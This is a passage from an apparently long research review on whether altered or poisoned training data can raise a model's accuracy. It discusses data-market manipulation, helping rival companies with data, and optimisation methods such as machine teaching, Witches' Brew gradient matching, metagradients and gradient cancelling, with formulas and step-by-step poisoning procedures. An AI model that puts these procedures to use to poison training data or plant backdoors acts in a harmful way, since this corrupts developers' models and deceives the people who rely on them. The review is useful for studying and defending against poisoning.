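Some remedies reduce the payment for data that resemble other sellers' data. But *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a method that resists exact copies may still fail when a seller paraphrases its data or splits them between several identities. A seller can also misreport its costs without changing its data. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* shows that this can be profitable under both of the paper's payment rules.

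*Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) warns of another kind of attack, in which an owner supplies poisoned data to lower the value of competitors' data. Here the incentive to earn more leads to ordinary, damaging poisoning.

The attack that comes closest to accuracy-increasing poisoning is in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025). In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Under many valuation methods, a party's credit is a weighted sum of the performance of models trained on different combinations of data,

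$$\phi_i=\sum_{T}\beta_i(T)\,v(T)$$

where $T$ is a combination of data and $\beta_i(T)$ is its weight for party $i$. A party can inflate its credit by improving the models with positive weights and damaging those with negative ones. Raising accuracy is therefore part of the attack, but so is lowering it, and the final model need not be any better.

Some markets would reward something other than accuracy. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) considers a market that values an example by how strongly the model memorises it. The sellers can change only their own data, don't collude and don't know the exact valuation algorithm. A seller could try to make the model memorise its data more strongly without making the data more useful.

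Even an honest valuation depends on the buyer's validation set. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that noise in this set, or the number of examples it contains near the boundary between classes, can change who gets the credit. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* predicts that a seller's adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model, become more valuable as the validation set contains more such examples. A seller who knows how the buyer chooses the validation set can therefore tailor data to the buyer's measure of accuracy.

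### Helping a rival company

People who object to a large technology company can give their data to one of its competitors. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) calls this conscious data contribution. The contributors want the competitor's model to become more accurate so that the large company faces more competition and perhaps changes its behaviour. They can keep using the large company's services, because two companies can use the same data.

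Vincent and Hecht simulated this with a large company with a full dataset and a small one with almost no data. They ran the simulation at different participation rates on four tasks: predicting film ratings, recommending Pinterest content, classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and detecting toxic comments.

1. Draw a random share of the users, from 1 to 50 percent. The photograph and comment datasets don't identify users, so for these they drew examples instead.
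2. Train the small company's model on the data from that share.
3. Train the large company's model on the full dataset, or on what remains if the contributors also delete their data.
4. Compare the two models, and repeat with five different random samples.

Because the tasks use different measures of performance, Vincent and Hecht expressed the result as the fraction of the large company's advantage over a baseline that the small company also achieved:

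$$\frac{\text{small}-\text{baseline}}{\text{large}-\text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the performance a company can achieve with very little data, or by recommending whatever is most popular. A value of 0.8 means the small company has closed 80 percent of the gap between the baseline and the large company's performance.

With 5 percent of users contributing, the small company got at least halfway on every task. Reaching 80 percent took 10 to 20 percent of users, and 90 percent took 20 to 40 percent. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the data gave 84 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of about 10 percent, which is no better than guessing. Small contributions have a large effect because the first examples improve a model much more than later ones. For the same reason, withdrawing data from the large company does little. When 30 percent of users also deleted their data, the measure rose by at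 most 0.05.

The figures for the two recommendation tasks are less impressive than they look, since each company tested its model on its own users. When Vincent and Hecht tested the models on a fixed group that included people who had contributed nothing, the benefit grew only in proportion to participation. A system that makes personal recommendations can't do much for someone it has no data on. The simulation also drew its contributors at random, whereas people who join a protest may resemble one another.

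These results support the motive, but provide little evidence about altering data to improve a model. The simulated users contributed ordinary data, and the small company's model improved because it had more data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) suggests more selective contributions, such as organisers recruiting fans of comedy films to improve a comedy recommender, or contributors filtering out old data that no longer reflect their tastes. Selecting data in these ways is still very different from calculating a change to each example.

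Something like conscious data contribution already happens when users switch services. Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, mention moves from Twitter to Bluesky and from WhatsApp to Signal and Telegram. They also propose that users give their chatbot conversations to a competitor, which could train its own model on the answers and any written reasoning that came with them. They argue that European and Quebec privacy law may give users the right to take these records with them.

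To test the idea, Libon and colleagues trained a small model on answers from a much larger one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Four question sets represented four communities of users, and the small model did better for each community when it also trained on another community's data. Real conversations are messier than these question sets, and a company that noticed it was losing users could try to make its model's outputs harder to learn from.

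Users could also choose how much to contribute. *Promoting User Data Autonomy During the Dissolution of a Monopolistic Firm* (2024) proposes that, when a monopoly is broken up, each user should decide which successor company may use which data. For example, a user could give a music company their listening history but not their location.

More accurate models don't necessarily put pressure on the company the contributors oppose. Vincent, Li and colleagues note that a small competitor may still lack capital, and that customers may find switching troublesome. Contributors to a public resource such as Wikipedia also can't choose who benefits, and the largest companies may gain most because they can afford to train the largest models.

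### Improving one's own data

Murphy hopes to make savings by altering a dataset once and reusing it in many training runs. He suggests that altered data could also help where new data are expensive or difficult to collect. The owner of the dataset both makes the changes and hopes to benefit from them, so there is no conflict of interest unless the owner passes the data on without saying what has changed. Whether the savings would cover the cost of making the altered data is an empirical question.

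### Is a helpful change an attack?

One objection to calling any of this an attack is that the change helps the supposed victim. Definitions of poisoning that require harm support this objection. Vincent, Li and colleagues use such a definition and treat conscious data contribution as a separate activity. Even Murphy's introductory definition, which requires outputs that the network's owner didn't intend, seems to exclude his own method, since an owner presumably wants correct answers.

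One reply is that changing someone's model without their consent is an attack whatever the effect. Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's computers and corrects mislabeled training scans. The resulting model is more accurate, but the hospital no longer knows what data the model was trained on, and the intruder could come back and do something worse. The hospital has good reason to treat this as a security breach. But the breach would be just as serious if the new labels had no effect on the model, so the improvement in accuracy isn't what makes it an attack.

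The argument from consent is weaker when there is no break-in. Someone who corrects an error in Wikipedia changes the training data of many language models without any developer's approval. It would be odd to call that an attack, because developers who collect public web pages know that strangers write and edit them.

Consent also depends on what the developer knows. In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the developer freely chooses the dataset but doesn't know about the backdoor. It has agreed to train on useful data, but not to let someone else control part of the model's behaviour. Consent therefore matters most where there is deception, and an undisclosed but harmless correction is at most a borderline case.

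Another reply is that people other than the model's owner can be harmed. A developer that trains on test questions consents to what happens to its own model but misleads its customers. This is a good reason to call score inflation dishonest, but it is less clear that the practice counts as data poisoning, since under most definitions the attacker and the model's owner are different people. If a supplier secretly includes the test questions in the training data, the developer is also a victim and the term fits better.

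Harming others doesn't by itself make a data contribution an attack. Ann loses part of her share when Ben improves his data, but this is ordinary competition if the improvement is real and Ben has been honest about it. The same is true when a large company loses customers because its users have helped a competitor. Conscious data contribution can also do other kinds of harm. Vincent, Li and colleagues point out that one person's genetic data may reveal something about their relatives, and that some uses of facial recognition may be harmful however well they work. These are reasons not to contribute the data, but they don't make the contribution an attack on the company that receives it.

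The most convincing reply is that an owner wants more than accuracy, and higher average accuracy can hide damage to privacy, to a minority of users or to the owner's control of the model. This answers the objection when the poisoned data plant a backdoor, because the developer would reject the data if it knew what they did. But the objection is still partly right, since the backdoor does the harm and the higher accuracy only helps get it into the model.

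On this view, the adoption motive is clearly adversarial. Score inflation is adversarial because it deceives whoever relies on the score, but it is an attack on the developer only if someone other than the developer causes it. Selling data is adversarial if the seller fakes the improvement or manipulates the division of credit, but not if the seller openly supplies data that really do improve the model, because the buyer then gets what it paid for. Helping a rival isn't adversarial if the data are genuine and the rival accepts them, and neither is improving one's own dataset.

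## How can altered data lead ordinary training to a better model?

Researchers have found several ways to tackle the bilevel problem for a neural network without trying every candidate dataset, which would be impossible. They developed most of these methods for attacks, but each could also be used to make a model more accurate.

### Machine teaching

In machine teaching, a teacher first decides which parameters a learner should end up with, then designs training data that will produce them. The learner was originally a human student, whose way of learning the teacher could describe mathematically. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, pointed out that someone who poisons a dataset has much the same task. They write a typical case as

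$$\min_{X}\;\tfrac12\,\|\hat\theta(X)-\theta^*\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|X-X_0\|^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the target, $X_0$ contains the original inputs, $X$ contains the altered ones, and $\hat\theta(X)$ is the model that training on $X$ produces. The first term is the distance between the trained model and the target. The second is the effort, or how much the data have changed, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

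The difficult part is $\hat\theta(X)$, because it is the outcome of a whole training run. For some simple models, such as logistic regression, the loss is convex, which means roughly that it has the shape of a bowl. Training ends at the bottom of the bowl, where the gradient is zero. Mei and Zhu therefore replace the training run with the equation $\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta;X)=0$, where $L$ includes any penalty on large parameters. Differentiating this equation shows how the bottom of the bowl moves when an input changes:

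$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial X}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial X}$$

The teacher trains a model on the current data, uses this formula to work out how each input should change, moves each one a little in that direction, and trains again.

For example, suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, to the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. Least squares gives a slope of $(1\cdot2+2\cdot3)/(1^2+2^2)=1.6$. The teacher knows the true slope is 2 but can change only the $y$ values. Adding $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to them raises the slope by $(\delta_1+2\delta_2)/5$, so the teacher needs $\delta_1+2\delta_2=2$. The solution with the smallest total squared change is $\delta=(0.4,\,0.8)$. If the teacher minimises the total absolute change instead, it leaves the first point alone and raises the second by 1. Mei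 and Zhu also find, for linear regression in general, that the measure of effort determines whether the teacher spreads small changes over the whole dataset or concentrates the change in a single example.

Their own experiments used fictitious attackers with harmful or pointless goals. In one, the attacker altered measurements of 1,600 wines so that a classifier would judge quality almost entirely by alcohol content. The method reached the target with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a cruder method. In another, the attacker made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, whereas removing the word from every email would have taken 390. The attacker could alter every input in the dataset, and only the effort term penalized large changes.

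To raise accuracy this way, the teacher needs a $\theta^*$ better than what the learner would find alone. An organisation with a large private dataset could perhaps train a good model on it, then alter a small public dataset so that training on it produces the same parameters. But the teacher must also know the learning algorithm exactly, which Mei and Zhu admit is a strong assumption. The method also doesn't extend easily to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex and the matrix in the formula has a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with 10 million parameters, the matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries.

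### Model-targeted poisoning

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) also starts from a target model, but its attacker can only add examples. Most attacks combine the task of choosing parameters that serve the attacker's purpose with the task of finding data that lead training to those parameters. This paper separates the two and works on the second, so its algorithm is the same for a harmful target and a helpful one, provided that some training set would produce the target.

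Let $D_c$ be the clean data and $\theta_p$ the target. The attacker repeats three steps.

1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on $D_c$ and all the poison added so far.
2. Search all possible inputs and labels for the example with the largest difference $\ell(\theta_t;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example.
3. Add that example to the poison, and stop if the difference was small enough.

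The chosen example is one that the target model gets right and the current model gets badly wrong, so training on it brings the current model closer to the target. Suya and colleagues prove that this works for convex losses with suitable regularisation. After $T$ additions, the largest remaining difference in loss is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(T)+S(\theta_p)-S(\theta_c)}{\gamma\,T}$$

where $S(\theta)$ is a model's total loss on the clean data, $\theta_c$ is the model trained on clean data alone, $\gamma$ is a constant for the given task and target, and $\alpha(T)$ grows only as fast as the logarithm of $T$. With enough poison, the attacker can get as close to the target as desired.

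They also prove that no attacker can reach the target with too few examples. Without the terms for regularisation, the bound says that for any other model $\theta$ that fits the clean data better than the target does,

$$|D_p|\;\ge\;\frac{S(\theta_p)-S(\theta)}{\max_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]}$$

where $|D_p|$ is the number of poisoned examples. Suppose that $\theta$ has a total clean loss 100 lower than the target's. Training will prefer $\theta$ unless the poison makes up the difference. If no single example can contribute more than 2, the attacker needs at least 50.

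Both formulas suggest that a target needs less poison if it already fits the clean data well. A more accurate model should therefore be an easier target, since it probably fits clean data much better than a deliberately bad one. This is an inference, because Suya and colleagues tested harmful targets, some of which required a lot of poison. They attacked a support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, which had learned to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Lowering its accuracy from 98.9 to 94.6 percent took 1,737 poison examples added to 13,007 clean ones, and lowering it to 85.9 percent took 6,192. On a dataset of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, just 32 poison examples lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 89.8 percent.

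The attacker in this method knows all the clean data and the whole training process, and retrains the model after every addition. Adding two copies of each example roughly halves the running time and makes the attack only slightly less successful. Even then, the method would be far too slow for a large network, and the guarantees wouldn't apply.

### Gradient matching

In gradient matching, the attacker chooses a direction in which to move the parameters, and alters some of the training data so that its gradients push them that way. This doesn't require a target model. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) used the method to make image classifiers give a wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$ to one chosen picture $x^t$. The attacker alters other, correctly labelled images so that they have a similar effect on training to $x^t$ labelled as $y^{\text{adv}}$. Adding the mislabelled picture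 itself would be simpler, but the attacker in this paper can't do that.

Let $u$ be the gradient that the mislabelled picture would have contributed, and $v$ the combined gradient of $P$ altered images:

$$u=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(f(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad v=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The attacker chooses the changes $\Delta_i$ to minimise

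$$\mathcal B(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. $\mathcal B$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. The gradients' lengths don't affect $\mathcal B$, so a poison gradient of $(0.3, 0.4)$ matches a target gradient of $(3, 4)$ perfectly, although it is only a tenth as long.

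Geiping and colleagues match the direction of gradients because their size varies enormously during training, so images that matched the target's size at one stage wouldn't match it at another. Direction also matters most for descent, because if the training gradient and the attacker's gradient are less than 90 degrees apart, a short enough step that lowers the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for whole training runs, provided the gradients stay aligned. They can't guarantee alignment, since they compute the poison at a single setting of the parameters, but in their test on a ResNet-18 network the average alignment stayed positive throughout training. For small and especially thin networks, they found that matching size as well could produce a stronger attack.

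The procedure is fairly short.

1. Take a network that has already been through clean training, and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Pick a small set of training images whose correct label is $y^{\text{adv}}$, and change each one slightly at random.
3. Shift, crop or flip the images at random, as the victim's own training probably will, and compute $\mathcal B$.
4. Adjust the pixels to lower $\mathcal B$, without letting any pixel change by more than $\epsilon$, and return to step 3. Geiping and colleagues do this 250 times.
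5. Start again from other random changes, eight times in all, and keep the best result.

This takes little compute because each adjustment involves only the altered images. Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in under four GPU hours. They estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier method that differentiates through a few training steps, would have needed more than 500 GPU days. They changed 0.05 percent of the images, shifting no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels, and a newly trained ResNet-18 gave the wrong label they wanted in 80 percent of attempts.

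Their attacker knows the victim's network architecture but not its starting parameters or the order of the examples. Wrong assumptions about the victim can make the poison much less effective. On CIFAR-10, poison computed without shifts and flips worked every time if the victim didn't use them either, but only about a third of the time if the victim did. Including them in step 3 raised the latter rate to 91 percent. In a separate benchmark, poison computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45 percent of cases on the same architecture and in 8 percent on an older one, VGG11.

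To aim for accuracy instead, an adversary could replace $u$ with $\nabla_\theta L(\theta;V)$, the gradient of the loss on held-out examples. Murphy's method is a variant that takes its direction from SAM. This task is rather different from Geiping and colleagues' attack. Clean data don't push a network to mislabel one particular otter, so even slight alignment with that goal can change the outcome. But for much of training, clean data already push the network towards lower held-out loss, so the altered images have to supply something that the clean ones lack.

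### Differentiating through the whole training run

Geiping and colleagues considered it intractable to optimise poison for a deep network directly, because this requires tracing each pixel's effect through every training step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is possible, even for models with billions of parameters.

Let $z$ be whatever the user can adjust, such as the pixels of some training images. Let $\mathcal A(z)$ be the model that training produces and $\phi$ its loss on held-out examples. The metagradient is the gradient of $\phi(\mathcal A(z))$ with respect to $z$. It shows how a small change to any part of the data would alter the finished model's loss. If $s_t$ is the state of training after $t$ steps, and each step computes $s_{t}=h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)$, the chain rule gives

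$$\nabla_z\,\phi(\mathcal A(z))=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)}{\partial z}$$

The first factor in each term is the effect of step $t$ on the final loss, and the second is the direct effect of the data on that step.

Computing the sum means working backwards from the last training step, which requires the state at every earlier step. Thousands of a large model's states would take up too much storage, so Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few and recovers the others by rerunning parts of the training. With 1,000 states and a branching factor of 10, it holds at most 30 states at a time and retrains the model the equivalent of three times. Differentiating a training step also takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. Improving a dataset requires repeating this whole procedure many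 times, because each run produces only one metagradient.

With standard training procedures, the final loss changed so erratically with the data that the metagradients were useless and often infinite. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also had to make training smoother, for example by moving the network's normalisation layers and scaling down its final output. The smoothest procedures still produced models nearly as accurate as those from the best procedures.

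They then used metagradients both to improve models and to harm them. To improve Gemma-2B, a small language model, they chose examples for fine-tuning it from a pool of about 270,000 instructions and answers. They started with a random selection, then repeatedly added copies of examples that, according to the metagradient, would lower the loss on sample questions from a benchmark, and removed copies of examples that would raise it. They did this for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BBH, a test of reasoning.

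To harm, they altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5 percent. After computing the metagradient $g$ of the validation loss, they updated the images and their labels by

$$z\leftarrow\Pi\big(z+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the change and $\Pi$ returns any invalid pixel or label to the permitted range. There was no requirement that the images still look normal or that the labels be correct.

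| Test | Accuracy with the original data | With the best earlier method | With metagradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, selecting helpful data | 35.2% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| MMLU, selecting helpful data | 41.2% | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, poisoning | 92.4% | about 91% | 78% |

The poison also lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 percent under a standard training procedure without the smoothing changes. This matters because a real attacker can't make the victim use those changes.

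Replacing the plus sign in the update with a minus sign would turn this attack into accuracy-increasing poisoning with a budget of 2.5 percent. Engstrom and colleagues' main experiments don't include that test, so the table doesn't show how well it would work. The gains on BBH and MMLU came from control over the entire fine-tuning set, and they were measured on the same benchmarks that supplied the sample questions. Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because the method adjusts 270,000 counts to suit a handful of questions. Their other selection result is broader. In DataComp, a competition to choose image and caption pairs for training, they improved the average score over 38 benchmarks by about twice as much as the previous leader had.

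Metagradients can steer a model very precisely. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and used metagradients to set the reward for each paraphrase. When they further trained GPT-2 on the paraphrases, the changes in one corner of its output weights formed a QR code. The same method could target any differentiable measure, including loss on a benchmark. But the paraphrasing model wrote all the text used in GPT-2's further training, so the result doesn't show what an outsider could do with a few documents.

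### Better accuracy with no adversary

Most evidence that changed data can improve a model comes from people working on their own training sets. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), for instance, leaves each example $z_i$ unchanged but gives it a weight $w_i\ge0$, so that training minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$. It uses metagradients to choose weights that lower the loss on a small, carefully checked target set.

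They tested this on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The training data were about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and the target was questions in science, mathematics and coding. With equal weights, the loss on unseen questions of this kind was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 a model would get by always giving both answers even odds. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557, a substantial improvement, but in loss rather than accuracy. They measured performance more directly for another goal, ranking chatbots in the right order, and the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.541 to 0.625.

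The method takes a lot of computation, but the learned weights can be reused for other models. Weights that Driss and colleagues learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also helped models with up to 7 billion. To save computation, they differentiated through segments of the training run, and found that very short segments made the results much worse. *GUILD* (2026) uses metagradients to guide which demonstrations to collect next in imitation learning, where a system learns from recorded demonstrations.

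An outsider would find it hard to copy this, because Driss and colleagues can reweight every example and whoever trains the model has to use the weights. A supplier could imitate a higher weight by submitting duplicates, but couldn't reduce the weight of anyone else's data. Their method might also counteract an attack. When they mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the learned weights for those comparisons fell, and the model recovered its performance in almost all cases.

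Adding random noise to training inputs is a much older idea, and for linear regression its effect is easy to calculate. If each feature of an input $x$ receives independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, written together as $\varepsilon$, the expected squared error of a model with weights $w$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The extra term penalises large weights, a standard form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training data. Adding noise requires no knowledge of the model, but the noise can't be directed at a particular error. In the earlier example with two points, noise with a variance of 0.25 would lower the slope that minimises expected loss from 1.6 to $8/5.5$, or about 1.45, which is further from the true slope of 2. Noise also has little effect under a small budget. If only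 1 percent of the examples are noisy, the average penalty is 1 percent as large, and the noise on those examples would need ten times the standard deviation to restore it.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that, on large image collections, earlier attempts to train with random noise had failed to raise accuracy on clean images. They instead used adversarial examples, which are images altered in a way calculated to make the current network fail. Developers had trained on these for years to make networks harder to fool, but *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes lower accuracy on clean images as the general result. Xie and colleagues found the same when they trained a medium-sized network, EfficientNet-B3, only on adversarial examples. Its ImageNet accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared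 with 81.7 percent after ordinary training.

Training on a mix of clean and adversarial images can lower accuracy on clean ones. "Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" suggests that the problem lies in batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values according to their average and spread in each batch. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so normalising them together suits neither. AdvProp trains on both but uses separate normalisation layers for the adversarial images, and discards those layers after training. This raised the accuracy of the large EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5 to 85.2 percent. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points.

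AdvProp shows that training on images designed to cause mistakes can make a model slightly better on ordinary ones. But a poisoner who could only supply data couldn't use AdvProp as it stands, because the developer has to install the extra layers and the training procedure has to compute new adversarial images for every batch, against the current network. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp greatly increases the computation needed for training, and that simply cutting the training short to compensate severely reduces accuracy.

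## Why is accuracy harder to raise than to lower?

Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter a few of one model's training images, which lowered its accuracy by 14 points. When they used metagradients to choose another model's whole fine-tuning set, its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The two tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but there are good reasons to expect accuracy to be harder to raise than to lower. Most of them apply even to a classifier with a single adjustable number.

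### A worked example

Suppose that each input is one number. In the first class, the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In the second, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is the same. The two classes are equally common. A learner sees ten examples of each class, averages each set of ten, and puts a cut halfway between the averages. It assigns everything above the cut to the second class. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, a cut at $c$ has a population accuracy of

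$$a(c)=\tfrac12\,\Phi(1+c)+\tfrac12\,\Phi(1-c)$$

The best cut is at 0, where accuracy is 84.1 percent. The classes overlap, so no classifier can do better. If the sample means happen to be −0.6 and 1.4, the learner puts the cut at 0.4, and accuracy is 82.2 percent.

An adversary may add one example, $x$, to the second class, which changes that class's mean to $(14+x)/11$.

| Example added | Mean of the second class | Cut | Accuracy |
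|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.4 | 82.2% |
| −7.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 84.1% |
| 10.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 77.2% |
| −16.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 82.2% |

The examples at −7.4 and 10.2 are equally far from the original class mean, and each moves the cut by 0.4. But the helpful one raises accuracy by 1.9 points, while the harmful one lowers it by 5.1.

The gain can't be any larger because 84.1 percent is the highest possible accuracy, but poisoning can lower accuracy by much more. An example at 1,000 would move the cut to about 46, so the classifier would assign almost everything to the first class and be right half the time.

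The accuracy curve is also flat at the top. Near the best cut, $a(c)\approx 0.841-0.121\,c^2$, so the loss in accuracy is proportional to the square of the distance from the best cut. Moving the cut from 0.4 to 0.2 gains 1.4 points, moving it from 0.2 to 0.1 gains about 0.4, and moving it from 0.1 to 0 gains only 0.1. An adversary therefore gains less from each further improvement as the model approaches the best possible one, while a large enough shift in any direction still lowers accuracy a lot.

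Finally, the adversary has to know which way to move the cut, and how far. Nothing in the twenty training examples shows that 0.4 is too high. An adversary who tossed a coin to choose between adding −7.4 and 10.2 would lower accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Even knowing the right direction isn't enough, since an example at −16.2 moves the cut so far that accuracy is no higher than before. Someone who wants to lower accuracy hardly needs to know any of this, because every example above 1.4 or below −16.2 lowers it.

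The helpful example also looks like a mistake. A value of −7.4 is about 2.7 million times more likely under the first class than under the second, so a careful inspector would delete it or correct its label. The harmful example at 10.2 is also an outlier, but its label is correct. The example at −7.4 helps only because it offsets a chance error in this particular sample. If the sample means had been −1.4 and 0.6, making the cut too low by the same amount, adding −7.4 to the second class would have reduced accuracy from 82.2 to 77.7 percent.

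### Which models can poisoned data produce?

In the example, one added point can put the cut anywhere. But Suya and colleagues' lower bound implies that, for many real models, the adversary needs a minimum amount of poison to reach a given target. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives a minimum that is easier to calculate.

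They start from a target $w$ and ask whether training could settle there. Let $g(\mu;w)$ be the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at $w$, and $g(\nu;w)$ the average gradient on the poison. Let $\varepsilon_d$ be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so that adding 300 examples to 10,000 gives 3 percent. The target is reachable if some poison satisfies

$$g(\mu;w)+\varepsilon_d\,g(\nu;w)=0$$

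The poison's gradients must exactly cancel the clean data's gradient at the target parameters. Otherwise the next training step would move the model away from them.

For logistic regression with two classes, this condition leads to a simple threshold. Yu (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short derivation. Write $t$ for the margin of an example under the target model, which is positive if the model gets the example right and large if it does so confidently. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, and the inner product of $w$ with the example's gradient is

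$$\langle w,g\rangle=\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

This quantity has no upper limit, since it grows indefinitely as $t$ becomes more negative. But it never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. An example with a much larger margin already has almost no loss, so its gradient is tiny. An example with a margin near zero has a larger gradient, but little of it lies along $w$. Taking the inner product of the reachability condition with $w$ then gives

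$$\varepsilon_d\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w,g(\mu;w)\rangle}{0.28},\;0\right\}$$

Below this threshold, no poison can produce the target, however cleverly the adversary designs it.

For a target that gets every clean example wrong with a margin of −1, the inner product is 0.73, so the threshold $\tau$ is about 2.6 and the adversary needs at least 260 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. If the inner product is negative, the threshold is zero, and any amount of poison is enough, provided the adversary can submit any input.

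A bad target doesn't always require many poisoned examples, though. A model that gets every clean example wrong with a margin of only −0.01 also has an accuracy of zero, but its threshold is 1.8 percent. At that threshold, the adversary needs poison with a margin of about 1.28, so the poisoned inputs must be more than 100 times as large as the clean ones. If they can be no larger than the clean inputs, the adversary needs about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a sufficiently extreme example can cancel any gradient.

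Lu and colleagues turned the condition into an attack called gradient cancelling:

1. Choose a target $w$ and compute the clean data's average gradient there.
2. Copy a random sample of the clean data to serve as the initial poison.
3. Adjust the poisoned inputs to reduce $\tfrac12\|g(\mu;w)+\varepsilon_d\,g(\nu;w)\|^2$, returning any input that leaves the permitted range, and repeat.

The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model after each adjustment. Gradient matching, by comparison, usually aligns only the direction of the gradients. Lu and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that training will end at a particular target.

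On a small artificial dataset, gradient cancelling reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100 percent to zero once the budget reached the threshold. For neural networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the threshold is only a rough guide. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the target was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean model and had a threshold of 129 percent. A budget of 129 percent lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, but a budget of only 3 percent lowered it by 13.7, so an attacker who just wants a bad model doesn't need to get close to the target.

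### The difficulty of knowing a better target

Lu and colleagues tested only targets that lower accuracy, but their formula, like Suya and colleagues' bounds, suggests that targets that raise it need little poison. The clean gradient is zero at the parameters that minimise the clean loss, so the threshold $\tau$ is zero there, and the gradient is small nearby. For example, if the inner product at a slightly better model is 0.0028, the threshold is 1 percent, and if it is negative, there is no threshold. The threshold should therefore hardly restrict an adversary whose target is near the clean optimum. This too is an inference, and limits on the poisoned inputs could still prevent the adversary from reaching that target.

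The same reasoning may extend to neural networks, which can often fit their training data in many different ways. The gradient on the clean data is close to zero at all of these solutions, but some are more accurate than others on new data. A small amount of poison might therefore be enough to make training end at a more accurate one.

Finding a better model is probably the main obstacle, if reaching one isn't. Lu and colleagues could find bad targets easily by changing the clean model's parameters directly to raise its loss on the clean data, within a limit on the size of the change. For a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, changing the parameters by half their overall size reduced accuracy from 99.1 to 74.3 percent, and changing them by their full size reduced it to 13 percent.

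Running this procedure in reverse would achieve very little. Ordinary training already lowers the loss on the clean data, so the adversary would end up with roughly the model the developer was going to get anyway. To find a better target, the adversary needs something the developer's training doesn't use, such as a larger or cleaner dataset, or a training method that gets more out of the same data. Murphy based his alterations on one such method, SAM.

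An adversary who already has a better model could use it as the target. Lu and colleagues suggest treating any target as a "teacher" and using the threshold to work out how much data would be needed to reproduce it in a student model. But an adversary with a better model and no hidden purpose could help more directly than by poisoning, by giving the developer the model or the data behind it.

### Keeping up the influence during training

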